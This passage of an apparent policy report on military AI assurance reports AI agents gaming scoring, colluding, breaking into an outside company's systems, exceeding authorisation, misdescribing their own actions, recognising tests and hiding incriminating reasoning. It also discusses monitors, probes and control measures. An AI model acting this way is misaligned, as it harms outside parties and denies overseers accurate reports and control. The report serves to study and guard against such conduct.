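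*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the models respond to the test itself. Several models refused to answer when asked outright whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study played when the same decision was a move in an academic game. War games may therefore overstate how readily these models would recommend a strike to a real commander. This is limited reassurance, because staff officers also run exercises, and a model that mistook a real crisis for an exercise could recommend a strike as readily as it does in a game.

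### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the public collection of AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records, and they described their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises, and each agent was meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in the attack.

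Many of these agents had impossible tasks because the exercises contained mistakes that nobody had noticed. They started looking for another way to get a passing score, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked. Agents joined in even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. Like the agent that closes alerts without investigating, they pursued the score instead of the task it was supposed to measure.

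The incident does not show that 700 agents out of 1,200 will attack outsiders whenever they get the chance. The exercises rewarded hacking, one of the models was an internal one that OpenAI calls "highly-persistent", and most of the agents that OpenAI started never joined the group. The investigators also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. Still, the incident shows that misconduct in a test can be real misconduct, because the agents entered a real company's systems.

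Other developers have had similar trouble. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta found agents escaping their test environments, and that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that the company's next public model, GPT-6 Astra, stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI staff, it was flagged about half as often for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Tests built from an organisation's real work are harder to recognise as tests, so this is relatively good evidence, although OpenAI was assessing its own product.

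Less than four weeks later, OpenAI shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it also inaccurately described what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* gives as a possible reason that the new model was less likely to give up before finishing a task, and reports Jain saying it was hard to train an agent that pushes through obstacles but stops at the limits of its permission.

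OpenAI's own tests caught the problem before release, which counts in favour of testing. But the shelved model was a newer version of a well-behaved one, and it was worse in this respect. An agency that has to adopt new models within 30 days therefore cannot assume that a new version will behave as well as the one it replaces.

### Reading the model's stated reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. People or other programs can read these steps for signs of an objective the agency didn't intend. The Hugging Face investigation depended on them, because METR could hardly have established from actions alone that the agents had recognised the attack as out of scope, or that they were seeking the scoring program and not the answers.

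A model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. Li and colleagues note that models without a reasoning stage mention in less than 1% of cases that they are being tested, yet their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of it. In Payne's games, models announced one move and chose another, and he could see the difference only because the rules made them record both.

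Stated reasoning may also be getting less informative. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, so it shows what the model can do when asked, not what it does by default. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its stated reasoning. A plan to deceive in the chain of thought is strong evidence against a model, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence in its favour.

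### Reading the numbers inside

The other approach is to look at the numbers a model computes while producing its answer, in the hope that they reveal what the text leaves out. Heidari and colleagues tried this for evaluation awareness in six models with openly available weights. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair stating that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted the model's internal numbers for one prompt from those for the other and averaged the results across pairs, which gave a direction that separates the two situations. They could then use this direction as a *linear probe*, scoring any new prompt by how far its numbers lay along it.

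In every model, at its best layer, the probe distinguished real conversations from test questions with an AUC above 0.7. A second model that read the models' answers found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of them. Across individual prompts, the correlation between the probe's scores and the second model's judgments never exceeded 0.19, and for most models it was no higher than for a direction chosen at random. Yet when Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal numbers towards the "test" side in four of the models, those models generally talked more about being tested.

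An inspector who read only the text would therefore have missed a distinction that was present in the models' internal activations. But an AUC just above 0.7 is modest, and a probe detects only what its designer chose to look for. Heidari and colleagues could check theirs because they knew which prompts came from tests. To build a probe for "pursues the objective we gave it", researchers would need models that resemble the one under inspection but are known to have the wrong objective. They could train such models on purpose, but a probe that works on those might miss an objective that arose by accident. Probing also requires access to the weights, which an agency that rents its model doesn't have.

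The most practical use of steering may be to improve ordinary tests. If engineers suppress the signal that goes with recognising a test and the model still behaves well, its good behaviour probably didn't depend on that signal.

### What arms inspectors could measure

Governments have long had to verify things that the other side would prefer to hide. Help Net Security gives an example from the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told the two missiles apart by detecting the neutrons each emitted. A model's weights provide no comparable signal of whether the model will escalate a conflict or ignore an order.

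The comparison is useful, but the main difficulty with a model is predicting its conduct in use, not getting access to it. An agency that holds a model's weights can see far more of it than an inspector ever saw of a Soviet missile, and can run it a million times. It can also identify the file by its cryptographic hash, more reliably than any neutron detector could identify a missile. The inspectors had an easier task because they only had to establish which of two known objects was in front of them, not predict from their measurements whether Moscow would fire it.

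Help Net Security suggests that countries could begin by monitoring the computing power each uses for military AI, because it leaves a physical trace. This might work for a treaty that limits the amount of training, but it would not reveal the resulting model's objective.

### Why narrow models largely escape the problem

The launcher detector turns a tile into a score. It can't contact other programs, and it has no later step in which to act differently. Its training never rewarded it for behaving differently under observation. If the testers draw their tiles at random from the same satellite's pictures that the analyst will use, nothing in a tile marks it as part of a test. The detector's weights stay the same until someone retrains it. Unless someone has planted a backdoor, it might do worse in the field than in the test only for ordinary reasons, such as haze or an unfamiliar truck.

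This is a good reason to prefer a narrow model wherever one can do the job. It doesn't help an agency that needs an agent to investigate intrusions, and it doesn't apply to a general-purpose language model with a narrow assignment. Such a model, used only to sort foreign newspapers, can still tell a test from real use, even if it has little opportunity to act on the difference.

To fill in the steerability row of the launcher detector's trust model, the agency can retrain the detector on several hundred pictures of a new launcher, then count how many new and old launchers it finds. For a cyber-defence agent, the agency would want results from replayed incidents, an estimate of how easily the agent could recognise them as tests, and a record of every known case in which that version exceeded its authority. This evidence could still fail to show that the agent has the wrong objective, so the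 agency also has to decide what the agent will be able to do before somebody can stop it.

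## Controllability: monitors, fallbacks and who can change or withdraw the model

Controllability requires that an agency can monitor its cyber-defence agent and take corrective action, which it can do without knowing what objective the agent pursues. If ordinary software lets the agent disconnect at most five machines an hour, and an administrator can reconnect them within minutes, even an agent with the wrong objective can do only limited damage. But corrective action takes both means and authority, and the agency may have neither when an outside company runs the model.

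### Two strategies

An agency can try to establish that a learned component deserves trust, or it can arrange the rest of the system so that little depends on it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call these the "trustworthy" and "dependability" perspectives, and mostly argue for dependability. Engineers traditionally insist on understanding a critical component's behaviour almost completely before anyone relies on it, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They would instead surround the learned component with *guards*, simpler parts that stop its mistakes from causing harm. Some guards can be conventional software that engineers verify in the usual way.

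Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, object to the shift in attention from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". Large models are hard to verify by proof, testing or scanning, which supports their view. A guard that limits what a component can do also works whatever causes the mistake, whether haze, a planted sentence or a backdoor.

However, engineers can build such a guard only if they can describe the harm in terms the guard can measure. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many guards would themselves need machine learning to perceive their surroundings, so they treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum.

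### Run-time assurance on the X-62A

Aerospace engineers use a form of guarding called *run-time assurance*. An untrusted controller proposes commands, a monitor checks them, and a switching rule transfers control to a simple fallback when necessary. The untrusted controller can be a neural network, a human pilot or another controller that is hard to verify. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until someone can prove the properties of neural networks that fly aircraft.

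The US Air Force tests learned controllers on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. They have flown it, including in practice dogfights in 2023, with safety pilots aboard who could take over. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run-time assurance system flown on the aircraft in September 2024. In those tests, a human pilot played the part of the untrusted controller.

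The pilot used the stick to request a roll rate and a load factor (the number of g the aircraft pulls). The fallback was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which took the aircraft away from any boundary ahead and kept it between the floor and ceiling.

The monitor must check whether the aircraft can still turn in time to stay inside its permitted area, not just whether it is inside now. The radius of a level turn is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 km. An aircraft heading straight for a boundary 1 km away is still inside, but that turn would carry it across. The monitor therefore repeatedly simulates the whole fallback turn from the aircraft's current position and finds the smallest margin, m, by which the turn would clear every limit. As long as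 m is above zero, the fallback turn would keep the aircraft within its limits.

The simplest switching rule would leave the pilot in full control until m reached zero and then take over completely. Singletary and colleagues wanted to avoid such abrupt changes, so their system blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command, where λ = e^(−βm)

The constant β determines how early the fallback starts to affect the command. For a boundary on the map, the system converts the margin into a time. If β is 1 per second (an invented value), the fallback supplies 0.7% of the command with five seconds left, 37% with one second left, and all of it when no time is left. Singletary and colleagues prove that an aircraft that starts with a way out always keeps one, under mild mathematical conditions on the commands.

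The proof therefore covers a learned controller as well as a pilot, but it applies to a simplified aircraft, a point mass flying in still air. The flights tested whether the result also held for the real aircraft. The pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet, dive through a floor of 18,700 feet and pull more than 4 g. The system succeeded on all 14 test points, although the measured load factor exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft takes a moment to respond to a command.

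If the tests were independent, fourteen successes would show only that the failure rate is below about 19%, so most of the confidence has to come from the proof. Engineers could produce one because the monitor and fallback are simple. The evidence for a learned controller is more limited. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports that a related monitor kept a neural network within its limits in a simulation of the X-62A, after the researchers had tuned it.

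Auto GCAS, an older system with a much longer record, predicts when an F-16 is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It contains no machine learning, and the untrusted controller is the pilot, who may have lost consciousness. By 2023 it had been in the fleet for nine years, and *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* credits it with saving 13 pilots.

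### What an imperfect monitor is worth

Suppose a component fails once in 1,000 demands, and a monitor catches 99% of the failures and triggers a fallback that always works. If every failure is equally likely to escape the monitor, the system fails once in 100,000 demands (1/1,000 × 1/100).

Now suppose the monitor cannot detect a tenth of the failures and catches 99% of the others. It misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 of all failures, so the system fails 1.09 times in 10,000 demands, about 11 times as often as before. Improving the monitor on the failures it can detect hardly helps. Even if it caught 99.99% of those, the system would still fail about once in 10,000 demands, because nearly all the misses are failures the monitor cannot detect.

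Ordinary testing is a slow way to rule out a blind spot in the monitor. To claim with 95% confidence that the monitor misses less than 1% of failures, engineers would need it to catch 299 in a row. If the component fails once per 1,000 demands, that takes about 299,000 demands. Testing the whole system for about as long could show directly that it fails less than once in 100,000 demands, so testing the monitor separately saves no time. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can validate the assumption that a component and its monitor fail independently.

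A simple monitor offers another route. Suppose engineers have proved enough about it to be 99% sure that it catches every failure. If they are wrong, it might catch none, and the system would then fail as often as the component. The average failure rate over both possibilities is at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or once in 100,000 demands again, without assuming that failures are independent. The simplicity of the X-62A's monitor matters so much because nobody could honestly be 99% sure that a learned monitor never misses a failure.

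False alarms also matter if the fallback carries risk. Suppose the monitor triggers the fallback needlessly on 1% of demands, and the fallback causes an accident once in 100 uses. In 100,000 demands, about 1,000 needless fallbacks would cause about ten accidents, compared with one failure that the independent monitor missed. The designers of Auto GCAS kept needless interventions rare by making the system wait until after a human pilot would have acted.

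### Monitors that have to look at the picture

The X-62A's monitor uses the aircraft's position, altitude and motion, which instruments can measure. A monitor for the launcher detector has to judge whether the detector can handle a given tile. A novelty detector is one such monitor, and the National Academies want another that recognises when a system has left its operating conditions. Both usually depend on machine learning, and they make mistakes for some of the same reasons as the component they monitor.

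Suppose an enemy covers a launcher with a new kind of net, and the image tile produces almost the same numbers inside the network as empty sand does. The launcher detector then misses it. A novelty detector that compares those numbers with the ones from training also raises no alarm, because they closely match the numbers for sand. It is more likely to react to a strange-looking vehicle that the network can tell apart from its training examples. The novelty detector may therefore miss the disguises that work best, in which case the figure of 1.09 in 10,000 would be optimistic.

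Collecting training examples for a novelty detector is also paradoxical, as the National Academies point out. Once engineers have pictures of an unfamiliar vehicle, they usually want to train the main detector on them, and then the vehicle is no longer unfamiliar. For the monitor that checks operating conditions, engineers must collect examples of all the ways a system could leave those conditions. They then need a threshold that catches nearly every departure without constant false alarms. As with a novelty detector, nobody can check before deployment whether the examples are varied enough.

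An agency can reduce the overlap by using information that doesn't come from the picture. Ordinary software can read the date, the coordinates and the satellite's identity from the image file, calculate the sun's angle, and reject a tile of snowy forest if the detector was trained on desert in clear daylight. A weather report can warn of dust. These checks don't share the detector's weaknesses, but they won't find a net in the desert.

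Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, explain why this problem is hard to solve. A guard needs an accurate model of the world to work out which actions are safe. In a self-driving car, a learned perception system builds that model, and from the dependability perspective nobody can assure the model's accuracy. The launcher detector only does perception, so this difficulty applies to everything it does.

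### Target recognition has no level turn

Even with a perfect monitor, a system needs a safe fallback. When a self-driving car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest that it slow down and move closer for a better look. A satellite can't do this. An agency could request another picture on a later pass, but by then a mobile launcher may have driven away.

There is also no safe default answer for doubtful tiles. If the system treats them all as empty, the commander may send troops into range of a missile. If it treats them all as launchers and something downstream acts on the flag, the result may be a strike on a fuel truck. Holding fire is a reasonable default for a planned strike, where delay does little harm, but a poor one for a ship's defences when the object in doubt may be an incoming missile.

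The remaining fallback is to send doubtful tiles to a person. In the invented example, the analyst opens 1,094 flagged tiles out of 100,000, which takes about three hours at ten seconds each. If a monitor rejects another 10,000 tiles because of haze, she needs more than 30 hours. A dust storm could make the monitor reject all 100,000 at once, which would take one person about 278 hours. Doubtful inputs tend to arrive together, so the fallback is likely to be overloaded on the days when the agency needs it. (How well people perform as monitors is a separate question.)

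The controllability row of the launcher detector's trust model includes the claim that the agency notices a fall in performance within a week and can return to searching by hand. Checking unflagged tiles at random is a weak way to detect such a fall. If the detector's hit rate fell from 95% to 80%, only about one unflagged tile in 5,000 would contain a launcher. Analysts who checked 1,000 tiles a day would find one or two missed launchers in a week, which is hard to distinguish from bad luck.

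The agency could instead mix 20 recent tiles that show known launchers into each day's images, making 140 a week. At a hit rate of 95%, the detector would miss about 7 of them, and at 80% it would miss about 28. An alarm at 15 misses would go off by mistake in fewer than one week in 100, and would catch a fall to 80% more than 99 times in 100. This is good evidence that somebody would notice a broken camera or a faulty update. The test wouldn't reveal a new disguise, because the agency can only plant launchers it has already found.

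To support the claim about searching by hand, the agency could switch the detector off without warning for a day and count what the analysts find. They may have become slower since the detector took over most of the search.

### The vendor clause

Corrective action includes switching to an earlier version of a model or refusing an update, but a supplier may be able to prevent both. The June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no commercial entity or adversary has the capability to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system that their people depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It is not entirely clear from this wording whether approval would excuse only a modification or also a shutdown, but the White House fact sheet applies it to both. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*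 summarizes the clause as a ban on "kill switches".

Contracts normally govern what a supplier may do, but this clause concerns what a supplier is able to do. Agencies are to comply "through contractual clauses or other means". A contract could forbid a company to switch off a model that runs on its own computers, and make it pay damages if it did, but the company would still be able to switch the model off. A contract also would not stop an adversary who broke into the company's network. Read literally, the clause therefore requires technical measures as well.

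The White House also directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with waivers of up to a year where national security requires them. The threat of losing contracts may deter a supplier from withdrawing a model, but ending a contract doesn't restore a model that has already been withdrawn.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

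The memorandum appeared three months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to the company's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began insisting in September 2025 on access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The talks failed, and on 4 March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a *supply chain risk* under two laws. The designation stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

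The Pentagon argues that it can't depend on a model whose maker may block lawful missions. The judges who sided with it noted that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their conclusion that the department "reasonably feared" that the company might manipulate Claude's design to stop the model performing authorised tasks. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

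Anthropic replies that the law is aimed at hostile foreign actors, and that the Pentagon skipped the required procedure and was punishing the company for speaking publicly about AI safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the military must make operational decisions. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he argues that the two exceptions concern broad areas of use and that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

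The courts have disagreed so far. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation made under one of the laws. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that the government had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

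Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

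An unannounced change by the supplier would be a more serious problem for trust than an announced restriction, because it would make every earlier test result out of date. An agency can test for an announced restriction and use another model for the excluded tasks. The Pentagon still has reason to worry about such restrictions, since a model trained to refuse one task may also refuse a permitted task that resembles it, but testers can measure how often that happens.

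Judge Lin saw no good evidence that Anthropic would make such a change, but any company that runs a model on its own computers could make one, including companies that have never quarrelled with the Pentagon. If the test is whether a company could make the change, as it is in the memorandum, blacklisting one company leaves the Pentagon just as exposed to the others. The dispute also showed that a customer can decide to withdraw a model. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its workflows this year, so an agency's plans for losing a model should cover an order from its own department as well as a supplier's refusal.

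### Who holds the weights

The memorandum doesn't specify who should hold a model's weights, although this largely determines whether an agency can satisfy the vendor clause.

| Arrangement | Who can change or withdraw the model | What the agency can examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier hosts the model | The supplier, or an intruder in its network | The model's answers | The agency has to take the supplier's word for the version |
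| The government holds the weights | The government, or an intruder in its network | The answers, the fingerprint of the file and the numbers inside | The model ages, and any built-in refusal or backdoor remains |
| Several suppliers each host a model | Each supplier, for its own model | The answers of each model | The replacement may be untested for the task |

The advantages of hosting are that the supplier provides the computers, repairs flaws quickly and can watch for misuse. An agency that holds the weights has to do all this itself and may lack the staff. If its licence allows, it could train the model further to stop it refusing a task, but the result would be a different model, and the agency would need to repeat its tests.

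The White House's remedy for dependence on one company is to bring in models from several. If each of three suppliers had an independent 5% chance of withdrawing in a given year, the chance of all three withdrawing that year would be one in 8,000. But a single court ruling or a failure at a shared data centre could remove several at once, so the real chance may be much higher.

A second supplier also doesn't guarantee that the agency can switch models immediately. If the cyber-defence agent runs on one company's model, another company's model may respond differently to the same instructions and exceed its authority in different situations. The agency would have to test both models on replayed incidents and repeat the tests with each update, which roughly doubles the work. Otherwise, if it had to switch during an emergency, it would have no evidence of how the replacement performs the job.

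The choice is fairly easy for the launcher detector, which is small and does one thing. The agency already needs its weights to check the signature, so the agency should hold them, along with the previous version in case an update goes wrong. The choice is harder for a large language model, because the newest ones may be available only on the supplier's computers. If a supplier agrees, an agency could rent the newest model for daily work and keep the weights of an older, tested one on its own machines. The older model would be less capable, but the agency could practise switching to it, and no supplier could turn it off.

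## Calibrated reliance: how far an operator should depend on the output

Several safeguards around a learned component depend on a person. An analyst checks the launcher detector's flags, takes over the tiles it can't handle, and searches by hand if it fails. She makes the system safer only if she relies on the detector when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

### Trust that matches capability

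In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) call a person's trust *calibrated* if it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust tends to produce *over-reliance*. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust tends to produce *under-reliance*, as when operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

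*Resolution* is how much a person's trust changes when a system's capability changes. Suppose the launcher detector finds 95% of launchers in clear weather and 60% in haze. An analyst who expects 80% in clear weather and 75% in haze has poor resolution, because her trust barely changes when the detector gets much worse.

*Specificity* is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. An analyst who knows both figures but hasn't noticed this morning's haze lacks temporal specificity. Functional specificity matters even more here, because over nine in ten of the detector's flags are wrong, while only about one in 20,000 unflagged tiles contains a launcher. An analyst who trusts both results equally will misjudge at least one of them.

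### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

An operator can't work out which outputs to check from average accuracy alone. Suppose a translation model gets 100 of 1,000 messages wrong, and a linguist has time to check 200. If the errors are spread at random, she will catch about 20 of them. If they are all among 200 messages from one noisy radio channel, and she knows this, she can catch all 100. The model is 90% accurate in both cases, so she needs to know when a particular output is likely to be wrong.

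Many models attach a *confidence score* to each output to help the operator decide how far to rely on it. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 80% of outputs scored 80% are correct. In symbols, P(correct | score = c) = c for every score c. The invented figures below are for a model that identifies vehicles.

| Confidence score | Outputs | Correct | Share correct |
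|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 752 | 94% |
| 80% | 150 | 105 | 70% |
| 60% | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Average 94% | 1,000 | 882 | 88% |

The model is fairly accurate but overconfident at every level. An analyst who accepts all 800 outputs with a score of 99% would expect about 8 errors but would get 48. Engineers can often correct this by adjusting the displayed scores to match the test results.

Scores need resolution as well as calibration, meaning they must separate the flags that are more likely to be correct from those that are less likely. If the launcher detector gave every flag a score of 8.7%, the share of its flags that are correct in the field, its scores would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the analyst choose which tile to open first.

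A model's confidence scores can lose their calibration when it moves from testing to the field. In a test set where half the image tiles contain launchers, a tile with a calibrated score of 99% has odds of 99 to 1 of containing one. Where only one tile in 1,000 contains a launcher, the odds for the same tile are 99 to 999, or a chance of about 9%. Engineers can correct for this if they know how common launchers are in the field. A language model's statement that it is "highly confident" needs the same scrutiny, because its reliability is unknown until somebody counts how often such answers are right.

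### Experiments on following advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automation more than its performance warrants. A person makes an error of *commission* by acting on a wrong output, and an error of *omission* by failing to act because the system raised no alarm.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Participants were told that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing.

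In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated chance of a change was 19% for people least familiar with AI, 29% for those somewhat more familiar, and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Some of the changes were corrections, though, because the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

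Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In easy rounds where the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

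Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Knowledge and experience of AI didn't predict who would follow wrong advice once the researchers controlled for the other factors.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably misleading as evidence of alarming under-reliance, because for the cadets it seems to include rounds in which they had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. It is a share of 516 trials, close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice that the design would produce (236 × 5 × 4/9, or 524).

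Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of good calibration. But the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, because chance determined whether the advice was right. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, which is sensible only if such claims are usually true.

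Neither experiment measured errors of omission, which matter most to a commander who assumes that a valley the system hasn't flagged is clear. In both, the advice was a simple identification. An analyst who reads a language model's three-page assessment has much more to check, and the prose may persuade her in ways that a one-word answer can't.

### Whether explanations help

An explanation could improve reliance by exposing a bad reason for an output. If the launcher detector highlighted the pixels that most affected its score, an analyst might notice that they showed concrete rather than the launcher. But an explanation could also just make every output more convincing, including the wrong ones.

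Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that the best designs make users check outputs independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Similarly, the airport security officers who were offered more information by their face-matching program rated it better, but they were not clearly more accurate.

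Frame, Coulthard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Whether to trust* that a model's explanation may look wrong to an expert even when its answer is right, because people judge an explanation by comparing it with their own understanding of the task. A model that outperforms the expert must sometimes disagree with her, and she then needs outside evidence of the model's performance.

Frame and colleagues propose showing users two recommendations side by side, one from the learned model and one from a program with expert-approved rules, so that users can see where they differ. Their pilot involved ten people trying to sleep better, so it provides little evidence about intelligence work. The idea also wouldn't suit the launcher detector, since nobody can write rules for recognising a launcher.

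*Declared* trust is what people report in a questionnaire, while *demonstrated* trust is what they show by acting on a recommendation. Trust is *deserved* if acting on it leads to better results. An agency should be careful with questionnaires. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected more of its failures (53%) than low scorers did (19%).

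### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Patriot's rules for attacking targets came from an older missile defence system, not from training data, but its crews had the same job as people who supervise a learned component.

The equipment that identified the Tornado as friendly had failed, and Patriot classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

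Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that a person could check again before Patriot fired. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how this safeguard failed. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare to fire. The batteries were in automatic mode, so one fired as soon as its launcher was ready. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F-18 instead. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, had warned about its automatic mode in 1992.

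The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, so nine of its 11 engagements (82%) were correct. That is far better than the launcher detector's 8.7%, but it was intolerable because nobody could undo a mistake. The board also found that a battery could be "very much alone", with poor links to other sensors that might have contradicted its own.

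In the Tornado shootdown, the over-reliance was in the procedures. US Central Command found that the crew had followed them and had not been negligent, American Forces Press Service (2004) reported. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, similarly traces automation bias to organisations and technical design as well as to users.

The military went from over-reliance on Patriot to under-reliance within weeks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to wait for permission, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war.

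### The human-in-the-loop argument

Officials often answer doubts about military AI by promising that a human will make the final decision. As an argument, this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person reviews every output before it can cause harm.
2. That person has the time, the independent information and the skill to disagree.
3. So the person will stop the component's mistakes, and the system is acceptable even if nobody can show that the component is trustworthy.

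The argument for having an analyst in the loop is fairly strong for the launcher detector's false alarms. She can open all 1,094 flagged tiles in about three hours. Suppose she accepts 90% of the launchers and 2% of the false alarms. Her report will contain about 86 launchers and 20 mistakes, so 81% of the detections in it will be right. If she is rushed and accepts 20% of the false alarms, the report will contain about 200 mistakes, and only 30% of its detections will be right. The benefit of having her in the loop therefore depends on her error rates, which somebody has to measure.

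The argument fails for the five launchers that the detector misses. Nobody opens those tiles, so the first premise is false.

At 1,000 targets a day, time is the obvious problem. A single reviewer on a 12-hour shift would have 43 seconds per target. Twenty reviewers would have about 14 minutes per target, if one approval is enough and nobody has other work. Reviewers may not have been this rushed with the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran, because planners had spent months or years on the list. But someone still had to confirm that old entries were up to date.

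More time doesn't help a reviewer who has no independent information. If the maps did not show the school in Minab as a school, a reviewer who spent an hour checking the target against them would have found nothing wrong.

Operators find it harder to maintain their skills when the machine does most of the work. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing after the Patriot shootdowns found that some of the operators' skills for keeping track of aircraft had "atrophied" over 12 years of training that focused on ballistic missiles. Operators also find it harder to stay attentive. A general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently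 accurate than when its accuracy varies, so improving a component can weaken the human check on it.

### Training, design and measured teams

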